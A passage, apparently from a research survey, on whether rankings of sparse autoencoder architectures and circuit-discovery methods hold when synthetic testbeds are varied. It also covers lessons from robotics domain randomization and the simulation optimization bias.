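Users still need a default method, and software has to start with some setting. Someone with a new dataset often doesn't know the noise distribution or how strongly the hidden features are correlated, so a list of conditions they can't check doesn't help them. They should choose the method with the smallest loss over the plausible variants, which may not be the one that wins most often. Using the mean loss requires choosing how to weight the variants, while using the largest loss avoids that choice but can let a single odd variant determine the result.

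How much the two sides disagree depends on the mean loss of the best default, which researchers can calculate. This loss equals the average gain from a perfect rule for choosing a method by the type of data. On CausalArena's data with interventions, GIES has a mean loss of 0.01 across the three families, so even a perfect rule would add almost nothing. The gain is larger for CDFM and CauScale. Averaged over the five graph sizes, each scores between 0.41 and 0.42, while choosing the better one at each size gives 0.48. A user who has only these two methods would do better to choose by size, and can always do so because the number of variables is known.

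## What varying the testbed has shown about sparse autoencoder rankings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied six properties of SynthSAEBench, one at a time, and the ranking of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hardly changed. But every feature in those variants was still a single direction. When Hindupur and colleagues planted concepts with other shapes, some architectures went from perfect scores to poor ones. Methods for finding circuits inside a model have also ranked in a different order on artificial models than on real ones.

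### SynthSAEBench's six sweeps

The sweeps compare BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with three other architectures:

- Training a standard L1 SAE penalizes the sum of its latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and sets activations below it to zero.
- Matching Pursuit picks its latents one after another, each time taking the one that best fits what is left of the activation.

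On the default model, Matryoshka SAEs have the best MCC and F1, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit has the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fall in between, nearly tied. The best SAE reaches an F1 of only about 0.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, and these averaged 0.97, so the activations contain enough information to do much better.

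| Factor | Range | Effect on scores | Main order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 to 1,536 | explained variance falls in narrower models, except for Matching Pursuit | Matching Pursuit's lead on reconstruction grows in narrower models |
| Correlation strength | 0 to 0.25 | explained variance rises, except for Matryoshka; F1 falls slightly; MCC is mixed | held |
| Correlation rank | 1 to 100 | almost none | held |
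| Firing probabilities | all multiplied by one number, such as 0.5 | only Matching Pursuit's explained variance rises with the firing rates | held |
| Spread of magnitudes | 0.5 to 10 | MCC rises at high spread; F1 and explained variance fall | standard L1 has the best MCC at high spread |
| Hierarchy | depth 3 with 4 children per parent, or depth 6 with 2 | same general pattern | held |

The ranking therefore does not depend on the exact default settings. The two correlation sweeps are weak tests, though, because the generator limits how strong the correlations can get. Nobody knows how stronger correlations would affect the ranking.

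The choice of L0 may also have helped Matryoshka SAEs. In every sweep except the one over firing probabilities, all SAEs had an L0 of 25, which is close to the value that maximizes F1 for Matryoshka SAEs but not for the other architectures. A stricter test would give each architecture its own best L0 on each variant.

### The exception at high magnitude spread

A larger spread of firing magnitudes raises MCC and lowers F1 for every architecture. Strong firings make a feature's direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference by other features. The standard L1 SAE does poorly on the deeper hierarchy by every measure. At high spread, however, it has the best MCC of the five architectures, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they are not sure why.

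A mismatched L0 might explain the exception. A very large spread also removes many firings, because the program sets negative magnitudes to zero. At a spread of 10, a rough calculation from the default firing rates suggests that the L0 of the 4,096 most frequent features falls from 25 to between 12 and 16. The SAEs still had an L0 of 25, so they had more active latents than there were active common features to represent. An L0 that is too high can make BatchTopK SAEs mix features. The L1 penalty may limit this mixing by keeping the surplus activations small, but this is a guess. Retraining all five architectures on this variant at an L0 of about 15 would show whether the exception persists.

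### How Matching Pursuit fits the overlap

Varying the model's dimension suggests why Matching Pursuit reconstructs activations so well but recovers features so badly, which is hard to tell from the default model alone. In a narrower model, the feature directions overlap more, and four of the five architectures explain less variance. Matching Pursuit explains more, but its MCC and F1 fall. If it reconstructed better because it found more of the true features, its MCC should have risen too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit is fitting the overlap.

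The way Matching Pursuit picks latents makes this plausible. An ordinary encoder computes all its latents at once from the original activation. Matching Pursuit finds the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder, for k steps in total. It can pick a latent that doesn't represent any feature that is present, as long as the latent happens to point in roughly the right direction.

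Such chance matches are closer in fewer dimensions. The best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.23 with a given remainder in 256 dimensions, but only 0.09 in 1,536. Subtracting that match reduces the remainder's squared length by the square of the cosine, which is about 5% in 256 dimensions and less than 1% in 1,536.

The sweep over firing probabilities supports the same conclusion. Higher firing rates increase interference, and Matching Pursuit was again the only architecture whose explained variance rose with them. This evidence is weaker because the SAEs also had more active latents at higher rates.

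Anyone who ranked these SAEs by explained variance on a language model would put Matching Pursuit first, and would have no known true features to use to detect the problem. A more direct test of the explanation would be to start Matching Pursuit from the planted directions and check whether training moves it away from them.

### How correlation and a wrong L0 mix features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a test of this kind on BatchTopK SAEs in *Sparse but Wrong*. They planted five features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

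They then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Each of the other four latents took on part of the first feature's direction. Because this SAE started from the correct solution, its training must have favored mixing the features.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and a magnitude of 1 whenever they fire. B fires on 60% of the inputs where A fires and on 20% of the others, and the SAE has no active latent to spare for B. The decoder's constant term can supply 0.2 of B's direction on every input. With only that, the mean squared error along B, on inputs where A fires, is

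0.6 × 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.40.

Adding 0.4 of B's direction to A's latent brings the total to 0.6 and lowers the error to

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

The best amount to add is the difference between the two firing rates, 0.6 − 0.2. It is zero when A and B are independent and negative when B fires less often alongside A. Correlation therefore determines which features an SAE mixes, and a low L0 favors mixing them.

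This can reverse a ranking based on reconstruction. In the larger, 50-feature toy model described earlier, the trained SAEs reconstructed better than the correct one whenever their L0 was below the true value of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that at an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents bore little resemblance to the features. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare architectures, would lead researchers to reject the correct SAE.

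An L0 that is too high also mixes features, but it leaves many latents intact, whereas one that is too low affects every latent. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs had an L0 close to the true value across a wide range of sparsity penalties. On one layer of Gemma-2-2b, JumpReLU and BatchTopK behaved similarly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0 on a benchmark that tests how well a few latents can detect known concepts. Their near tie on SynthSAEBench, at an L0 of 20 to 25, may therefore not hold at higher values.

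*Sparse but Wrong* also proposes a way to look for the right L0 without knowing the features. The method projects a batch of activations onto every latent's direction, sorts the projections from highest to lowest, and takes a value well below those that should belong to active latents. If the latents are clean, this value is low because most of them have little to do with any given input. Latents that mix features raise it. In the larger toy model, the value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

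Simulator studies could use this measure to choose an L0 for each variant, and the same rule works on a real model. But it requires training SAEs at several values of L0, and the minimum can be shallow, as it was on one layer of Gemma-2-2b.

SynthSAEBench's sweep over correlation strength shows a mild version of the same effect, since explained variance rose for four architectures while F1 fell slightly. Matryoshka's explained variance didn't rise, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to dead latents. They suspect that the effects of overlap and hierarchy in this testbed are large enough to hide most of the effect of correlation.

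### Concepts that are not single directions

Hindupur and colleagues argue that every encoder contains an assumption about the shape of concepts. An encoder gives each latent a score, w·x + b, where x is the activation, and then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in some permitted set. For ReLU, that set contains every list without negative numbers, and for TopK, only those that also have at most k nonzero entries.

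The permitted set determines where a latent is active, which gives ReLU and JumpReLU the flat boundaries described earlier. A TopK latent fires when its score is positive and among the k highest, so its region depends on the other latents. If we ignore the constant b, doubling x doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged. This is why TopK can separate concepts by angle but not by distance from the origin.

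A latent can represent one concept cleanly only if its region contains that concept and no other. Hindupur and colleagues tested the consequences in two experiments.

The first dataset consists of clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. A straight line can separate a cluster from the rest if it is far from the origin, but not if it is near it. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on one that wasn't separable. A latent that fires on three equally large clusters would score 0.5, with a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, with about the same score on each.

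**Dimensions per concept.** The second dataset has five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for all five, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of the cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster varies along. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters and stayed below 20% for nearly all of them.

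A user choosing between ReLU and TopK should therefore expect TopK to do poorly when concepts differ in dimension. BatchTopK might do better because it fixes only the average number of active latents, but this comparison didn't include it. TopK ranked first in Korznikov and colleagues' tests, but every feature in those tests was a single direction, so that ranking may not hold when concepts differ in dimension.

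Hindupur and colleagues designed a fourth architecture, SpaDE, to handle both problems. Each SpaDE latent has a prototype, a point in activation space, and the latent's activity depends on how close the input is to that prototype compared with the others. The activities add up to 1, and any number can be nonzero. SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster and adjusted its number of active latents to each cluster's dimensions.

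That win is weak evidence that SpaDE is better in general, because the data consist of clusters separated by distance, as SpaDE assumes. Each input also belongs to only one concept. In SynthSAEBench about 34 features are active at once, so the inputs wouldn't cluster around one prototype per feature. SpaDE also had the best F1 scores on activations from a small language model and an image model, but the concepts there were parts of speech and image classes, which are also mutually exclusive. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present SpaDE as an example of fitting an architecture to the data, without claiming that it is the best SAE.

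### Scoring one latent or several

The limit of 0.5 applies to a single latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, ask what several ReLU latents can do together if a concept counts as present only when all of them fire. They treat a concept as a set of points and use its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all of them. For a finite set of points, their conditions are:

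- One latent can separate the concept exactly if its convex hull doesn't touch the convex hull of all the other points.
- A group of latents can separate it exactly if its convex hull contains none of the other points.

A cluster surrounded by other clusters fails the first condition but can meet the second, because each latent can exclude the neighbors on one side. On one such cluster, Zhang and colleagues found that ReLU's F1 rose from 0.41 with one latent to 0.89 with seven, and TopK's from 0.44 with one to 0.96 with three. TopK scored higher both with one latent and with several, but a reader who saw only the single-latent scores would conclude that neither SAE had learned the concept.

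A low single-latent score doesn't prove that the concept has an awkward shape, either. One ReLU SAE scored only 0.48 with its best latent on a cluster that a single latent can separate perfectly, because training had not produced such a latent. With three latents, the same SAE scored 0.996.

The number of latents used for each concept matters on real activations too. Zhang and colleagues tested ten image classes and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. For 13 of these 15 concepts, ReLU did best with several latents. But for 12 of the 15, the best result overall came from a single TopK latent. Scoring one latent at a time, as SynthSAEBench's F1 does, can therefore exaggerate TopK's advantage over ReLU, although TopK usually kept some advantage when latents could be combined. Reporting both single-latent and multi-latent scores would show how much of a gap comes from the scoring rule.

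Curved concepts may also make rankings depend on the sparsity at which SAEs are compared. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) tests TopK SAEs at many levels of sparsity on a testbed with 48 planted shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the spaces containing these shapes best at an intermediate sparsity. The test can't rank architectures because it includes only TopK. But if other architectures have different optimal sparsities, comparing them all at one L0 would favor whichever architecture has its optimum there.

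### Circuit-discovery methods on artificial and real models

SAEs look for features, while circuit-discovery methods look for the components and connections that a model uses to perform a task. Researchers have tested these methods on more than one kind of model. Four methods recur:

- ACDC goes through the connections from output to input and removes those whose removal hardly changes the output.
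- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, which is much faster.
- EAP-IG averages gradients over several points to make those estimates more accurate.
- Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by gradient descent, with a penalty on the number kept.

Tracr, a program that compiles simple algorithms into transformers, provides models with known circuits, but most of their weights are zero and their features don't overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models to follow the same algorithms. During training they swapped internal activations between inputs and rewarded the model when a swap inside the planned circuit had the same effect as in the compiled model, and when a swap outside it had no effect. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary models.

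On 16 of these models, Gupta and colleagues measured how well each method separated true connections from the rest. ACDC did significantly better than EAP and than SP, a version of Edge-SP that selects whole components. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly. Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found ACDC and SP about equal, but those tests covered only a few tasks and may have been too small to detect the difference.

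EAP's position seems to have changed more. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found EAP competitive with ACDC on three hand-studied circuits and ranked it first because it needs much less compute. Its poor results on InterpBench may come from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They kept training until the models passed the swapping tests on all validation data, then found that the gradients were very small, which could hurt methods that rely on gradients. If so, the low ranking of EAP and SP reflects a side effect of the training more than a general weakness.

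Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, make the comparison more directly by running the same four methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They made all circuits for a task the same size. The table shows the percentage of new prompts on which a circuit on its own gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, which asks for a later year, the score is the share of valid answers.

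| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, mean of ten | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Indirect object (choosing a name) | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-Than | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym (predicting a letter) | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

EAP-IG came first on all ten InterpBench models but on only one of the four pretrained tasks. Kendall's tau between the InterpBench averages and each of the four pretrained tasks is 0.33, 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33, in the order of the table. Four methods give only six pairs, so these values are rough.

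Some of the changes are also less meaningful. EAP-IG and Edge-SP differ by only 0.1 points on Greater-Than. On Docstring, even the published circuit matches the model just 34% of the time. On Acronym, the methods chose whole attention heads instead of connections, and EAP-IG produced only four different circuits. But Edge-SP's collapse on Acronym is too large to dismiss, and no one would have predicted it from the method's InterpBench scores.

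ACDC beat EAP on all four pretrained tasks and on seven of the ten InterpBench models. EAP's earlier success on hand-studied circuits may therefore have depended on how the circuits were scored. The 2023 comparison counted how many connections of a published circuit a method found, while Geng and colleagues measured behavior. These measures can give different results even when the true circuit is known. On one InterpBench model, EAP-IG's circuits matched the model on 100% of answers and the planted circuit on 97.8%, so a high score doesn't prove that a method found the planted connections.

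*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also combines an InterpBench model with real ones, and EAP-IG does better on it than EAP and most other methods. But MIB scores the InterpBench model by the connections recovered and the real models by behavior. If a ranking differed between them, it would be unclear whether the model or the metric caused the difference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later contest on the same benchmark, reports that entries that combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects were particularly successful.

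Researchers often choose between circuits by faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when the activations outside the circuit are replaced. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits found by the same method. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the circuit with higher faithfulness behaved worse in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained tasks. When the replacements were zeros, the rates rose to 28.9% and 41.2%. Testing on InterpBench would therefore make faithfulness look like a more reliable way to choose circuits than it was on pretrained models, although the circuits in the two groups may also differ in how hard they are to tell apart.

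The replacements seem to cause many of these errors, because the remaining components receive inputs they would never get in the full model. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 wrongly ordered pairs, the better circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 96 of them.

### Factors and combinations that remain untested

The most useful missing variant of SynthSAEBench is one without hierarchy. All the published sweeps kept the hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs are designed for hierarchy, so their lead might shrink or disappear without it. Training five architectures with five seeds each on such a variant would take about 7 GPU-hours if its firing rates match those of the default model.

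No published study appears to have varied the following factors in order to rank SAE architectures on SynthSAEBench:

- the number of features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied only to time the program
- how steeply firing frequency falls from common to rare features
- whether features that often fire together also have similar directions
- the share of features that need more than one dimension

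The sweeps also kept the SAEs at 4,096 latents, so they can't show whether width explains Korznikov and colleagues' opposite ranking.

The sweeps also never deliberately changed two factors together. The obvious pair to try is strong correlation and heavy overlap. Magnitude spread and the SAEs' L0 should also be varied together, to explain the L1 result.

The experiments with unusual concept shapes leave a larger gap. Hindupur and colleagues tested separability and dimension in separate datasets, neither of which had many concepts active at once. They didn't include Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs, and SynthSAEBench's sweeps didn't include SpaDE. A testbed with thousands of ordinary features and a growing share of circular ones would show whether SpaDE keeps its advantage when features are in superposition, and whether Matryoshka SAEs keep theirs when some features are curved.

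Each InterpBench model performs a single task, so nobody knows how circuit discovery methods would rank on a model with many planted circuits that share components. Gupta and colleagues suggest building such models. They also had three versions of the same programs (compiled, InterpBench-style and ordinarily trained), but ran only ACDC on all three, to check how realistic their models were. Running all the methods on the compiled and InterpBench-style versions would show whether the ranking depends on the program or on how the model came to implement it.

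## Domain randomization and overfitting to one simulator

A method that wins on one simulator can fail elsewhere, and robotics researchers have long faced a version of this problem. They train controllers in simulators because practice on a real robot is slow and can damage it. Training searches for the policy, or rule for turning sensor readings into motor commands, that scores highest in the simulator. If an error in the simulator rewards some behavior, the search will probably find that behavior, such as sliding along walls that would stop a real navigation robot.

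Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in a simulator fixed at the manufacturer's values for masses, friction and other parameters. These policies solved the tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they balanced a ball on a plate in only two trials, with 40 trials per policy, and never balanced a pole on a cart, with ten trials per policy.

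### Training on many simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy on many randomly drawn simulator settings instead of one:

1. Choose the simulator parameters to vary and a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), draw a value for every parameter.
3. Let the policy attempt the task with those values and record its total reward.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward, then go back to step 2.

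Domain randomization aims to maximize J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)], where θ is the policy, ξ is the set of randomly drawn simulator settings, and J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected reward under those settings. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomizing the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing those that do.

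In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used domain randomization to train a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Each simulated image had random colors and patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly different camera position and up to ten distracting objects. On real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of the best detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

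Accuracy depended heavily on variety in the training images. It dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of training, the error on real images with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its default) and the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5).

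| Policy | Randomized training | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | no | 0.51 | 0 | 10 |
| No memory | yes | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Sees the last eight steps | yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Learned memory | yes | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |

The first two policies differ only in their training, so randomization explains the rise from 0 to 0.67. Memory probably helps because a policy can infer the friction from how the puck has moved. The evidence that learned memory works better than a record of eight steps is weaker, since the gap on the robot is only about 1.6 standard errors.

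Some parameters mattered much more than others. Success on the robot fell from 0.89 to 0.25 without simulated sensor noise in training, to 0.29 with a fixed time between actions, and only to 0.64 with fixed masses for the arm.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone still has to choose the randomization ranges, and ranges that worked well can later stop working. OpenAI spent months manually tuning ranges for a robot hand that turns a block to a series of target orientations. The resulting policy averaged 18.8 consecutive successes on the robot. When the same team reran it after changes to the hardware and software, it averaged 4.0.

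Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of parameter ranges. Training starts with a single setting based on measurements of the robot. From time to time, the program fixes one parameter at the upper or lower end of its current range, draws the others at random and tests the policy. If the policy's average performance over several such tests is above a threshold, the program widens the range at that end by a small step. If it is below a second, lower threshold, the program narrows the range there.

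The policies were tested on the block task, where the maximum is 50 successes in a row. The simulated test always used the hand-tuned ranges.

| Ranges in training | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

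Only the hand-tuned and "large" policies had the same training time and settings, and their order reverses between simulation and the robot. The hand-tuned policy leads by 2.0 in simulation, about two standard errors, but trails by 10.6 on the robot, nearly three standard errors. The hand-tuned policy had an advantage in the simulated test because it had trained on exactly the ranges used there.

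With sensors inside the Rubik's cube to measure how far each face had turned, the best policy performed all the moves needed to solve a fully scrambled cube in two of ten trials, and at least half of the moves in six. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence.

### What robotics practice has kept

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) still counts domain randomization, which trains a policy on varied simulator parameters, among the most common approaches. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes two others that researchers often combine with it. Grounding corrects the simulator with measurements from the real robot, and adaptation at deployment lets the policy infer the real dynamics from its recent experience. In a 2018 study of a four-legged robot, for example, randomization alone was not enough. The team first had to improve the motor model and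 then randomized only what was still uncertain.

Randomization also takes less time and effort than it used to. Simulators that run on graphics processors sped up training by two to three orders of magnitude, and language models can now propose ranges that work as well as human-designed ones. But He and Xu report that people still choose ranges mostly by trial and error. One alternative is to choose them based on the robot's own results, as Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) did in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*. This requires a score on the real system, and researchers don't have one for how well a method recovers a language model's features.

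*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tests models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It found that randomizing the camera position and table height helped more than randomizing the lighting, background or clutter. Randomizing all five worked best, and redrawing them every frame worked better than redrawing them every episode. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to AI agents that use software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and motor faults with temporary software errors.

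### Why the best simulated score is too high

Training can use only a finite number of simulators. Let Ĵₙ(θ) be policy θ's average score on n randomly drawn simulators. For any policy fixed in advance, E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). But training picks the policy with the highest average, and that average tends to be higher than the policy's J(θ).

The proof is short. The highest score on the sample is at least as high as the score of any particular policy:

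max Ĵₙ ≥ Ĵₙ(θ).

Taking the expectation over the draws gives E[max Ĵₙ] ≥ J(θ). This is true for every policy, including the truly best one, θ*. Therefore

E[max Ĵₙ] − J(θ*) ≥ 0.

Muratore and colleagues call the left side the simulation optimization bias and prove that it can't grow as n increases. A policy's average score on n + 1 simulators is the mean of its average scores on the groups of n formed by leaving out each simulator in turn. Picking the best policy separately for each group gives a mean at least as high as any single policy can achieve across all the groups. So the expected best score on n + 1 simulators is no higher than on n.

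Suppose friction is low or high with equal probability. One policy scores 10 on low friction and 0 on high, a second does the reverse, and a third, robust policy scores 8 on both. Their expected scores are 5, 5 and 8, so the robust policy is best.

| Simulators drawn | Expected best score on the sample | Bias | Expected true score of the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 6.5 |
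| 4 | 8.25 | 0.25 | 7.63 |
| 8 | 8.06 | 0.06 | 7.79 |

Two sampled simulators have the same friction half of the time, and a specialist policy then scores highest, with 10. Otherwise the robust policy scores highest, with 8, so the expected best score is 9. The chosen policy's true score averages 6.5, so its sample score is 2.5 points too high on average. The bias accounts for 1 of those points. The other 1.5 are the average optimality gap, J(θ*) − J(θ), which is how far the chosen policy's true score falls below that of the best policy.

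### Estimating the gap on fresh simulators

Nobody can calculate the optimality gap directly, because that would take infinitely many simulators and knowledge of the best policy. Muratore and colleagues estimate it by training a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then drawing a new set and training a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. They then run both policies on the new set. Because the reference policy was trained on that set, it outperforms the candidate, in expectation, by at least the candidate's true gap.

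If the candidate in the example is the low-friction specialist, its true gap is 8 − 5 = 3. On two new simulators, the best policy beats it by 0 if both have low friction, by 10 if both have high friction, and by 3 if they differ. The estimate therefore averages 4, which is the true gap of 3 plus the bias of 1. A single estimate can still be far too low, and here it is zero a quarter of the time.

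For this reason, Muratore and colleagues train several reference policies and calculate an upper confidence bound for the gap. They keep drawing more simulators and training new candidates until the bound falls below a chosen threshold.

The resulting policies usually worked on the real machines, but so did those of EPOpt, another randomization method without the stopping rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence for randomization than for the rule. The estimate of a candidate's gap also depends on good reference policies. If training gets stuck and produces a poor one, the estimate is too low.

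The bias comes only from training on a limited number of sampled simulators. A policy can exploit an error that all the simulators share, no matter how many it trains on.

### When randomization fails

Randomization ranges that are too wide can produce mediocre policies. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a pendulum whose mass and length they kept hidden. A second simulator stood in for the real system. Its pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while an engineer would have assumed 1.0 for both.

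| Training | Score on the hidden system |
|---|---|
| Assumed values, no randomization | −771 |
| Values from 0.5 to 1.5, which exclude the true mass | −764 |
| Values from 0.3 to 3.0, which include both true values | −749 |
| Values estimated from ten measured runs, no randomization | −344 |

The first three scores are statistically indistinguishable. The widest range included the true values, but Rizvi and Tomar explain that a policy trained across the whole range was mediocre on any specific pendulum. They acknowledge that too little training may also have contributed.

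Akkaya and colleagues found the opposite, that wider ranges greatly improved results on the robot. The two findings are compatible because the pendulum had only two unknown values, and once these were right, the simulator matched the hidden system exactly. No simulator setting could match the robot hand, so measurement alone couldn't close the gap. The hand experiment also used a policy with memory and widened the randomization ranges gradually. Still, wider ranges aren't always better on real robots. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites work on soft objects in which some randomization of the camera position helped but too much did harm.

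Randomizing a parameter over a range that excludes its real value offers no dependable protection. It made no difference in the main pendulum experiment, although it helped when the true values were even further from the assumed ones. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that automatically widening the ranges affects only the parameters that someone chose to randomize, so it doesn't solve this problem.

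Averages can also hide rare failures. A policy that scores 10 on 95% of simulators and 0 on the rest averages 9.5, so training to maximize the average would favor it over one that always scores 9. EPOpt instead maximizes the average over the simulators where the policy scores lowest. On the worst 10%, the first policy averages 5 and the second 9. This approach lowers performance under ordinary conditions, as Muratore and colleagues observed in their own tests of EPOpt. According to He and Xu, this caution is worthwhile if the real conditions are unknown and failure is expensive, and wasteful otherwise.

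### When theory predicts success

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that randomization can work without any real data. They treat the simulator as a set of possible worlds and measure how much less reward the trained policy earns in the real world than the best policy for that world. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this loss can't exceed H. Under their conditions it grows only about as fast as √H, and even more slowly if the set is finite and its worlds differ noticeably from each other. Ignoring constants, a loss of √H over 10,000 steps is 100, or 1% of the maximum possible total reward.

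The result requires three conditions:

- One of the simulated worlds must match the real one exactly.
- The policy must have memory, so that it can work out which world it is in and then act accordingly.
- The policy must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time, so that no early mistake is permanent.

Akkaya and colleagues' results support the role of memory. In simulation, their policy flipped the cube about 1.6 seconds faster after some practice in a trial, and it slowed down again when they erased its memory. But the third condition arguably fails for a robot hand, which can't pick the cube up again after dropping it.

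The guarantee also weakens quickly as the set of worlds grows. According to Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, the bound for clearly different worlds grows roughly with the cube of their number, so doubling the number of worlds makes the bound about eight times as large. They instead study fitting the distribution of simulator parameters to recorded data from the real system, and prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true values with enough data. The proof also assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system and that the data are sufficient to identify its parameters.

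*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026) notes that the known bounds apply only to a finite number of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range. The theory helps explain why randomization can work, but it can't guarantee success for a typical robot.

### What carries over to comparing methods

Robotics researchers randomize a simulator to make one policy robust, while benchmark designers vary it to test whether method rankings hold. A benchmark shouldn't narrow a range when performance drops, as in robotics, because the ranking may reverse on those difficult variants. Wide ranges are also less harmful in a benchmark because a separate SAE is trained on each variant, so it doesn't have to compromise between variants unless the same settings are used for all of them. Pretrained causal discovery methods are more like robot policies,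 since they learn from many randomly drawn causal models.

The simulation optimization bias does carry over. In the inequality, θ can stand for a method together with its settings, so lucky variants as well as lucky seeds can inflate the best average over n tuning variants. Suppose ten settings of method A are exactly as good as method B over the whole range, but each setting's score varies independently between variants, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the ten will beat its true average by about 1.54 × 0.05/√n, which gives A a false lead of 0.038 with four variants and 0.017 with 20. New seeds on the same variants won't remove this lead, because it comes from which variants the researchers drew.

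The remedy is to tune on one random set of variants and report results on another. For five SAE architectures, the procedure could be:

1. Before any training, draw 20 variants for tuning and 40 for testing from the same ranges, plus ten test variants from outside them.
2. Try ten settings of each architecture on the tuning variants, and keep the setting with the best average on the main metric.
3. Run the chosen settings on the 50 test variants with two new seeds each.
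4. Report the results inside and outside the tuning ranges separately.

This takes 1,000 runs for tuning and 500 for testing, the same total as the sample of 60 variants with five seeds described earlier.

The 40 test variants inside the ranges remove the selection bias but provide no evidence about conditions outside them. The ten variants outside the ranges can provide that evidence. Some can extend a factor, for example by testing models with 256 and 1,536 dimensions after tuning on models with 512 to 1,024. Others can change something that stayed fixed during tuning, such as the presence of a feature hierarchy. If Matryoshka SAEs led on every variant with a hierarchy and lost without one, a user would know that their lead depends on the hierarchy. Averaging the results across all 50 variants would hide this.

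The outside variants should also be equally unfamiliar to all the methods. In the block experiment, the simulated test was familiar to one policy and new to the other, and the policy that scored higher in simulation did worse on the robot.

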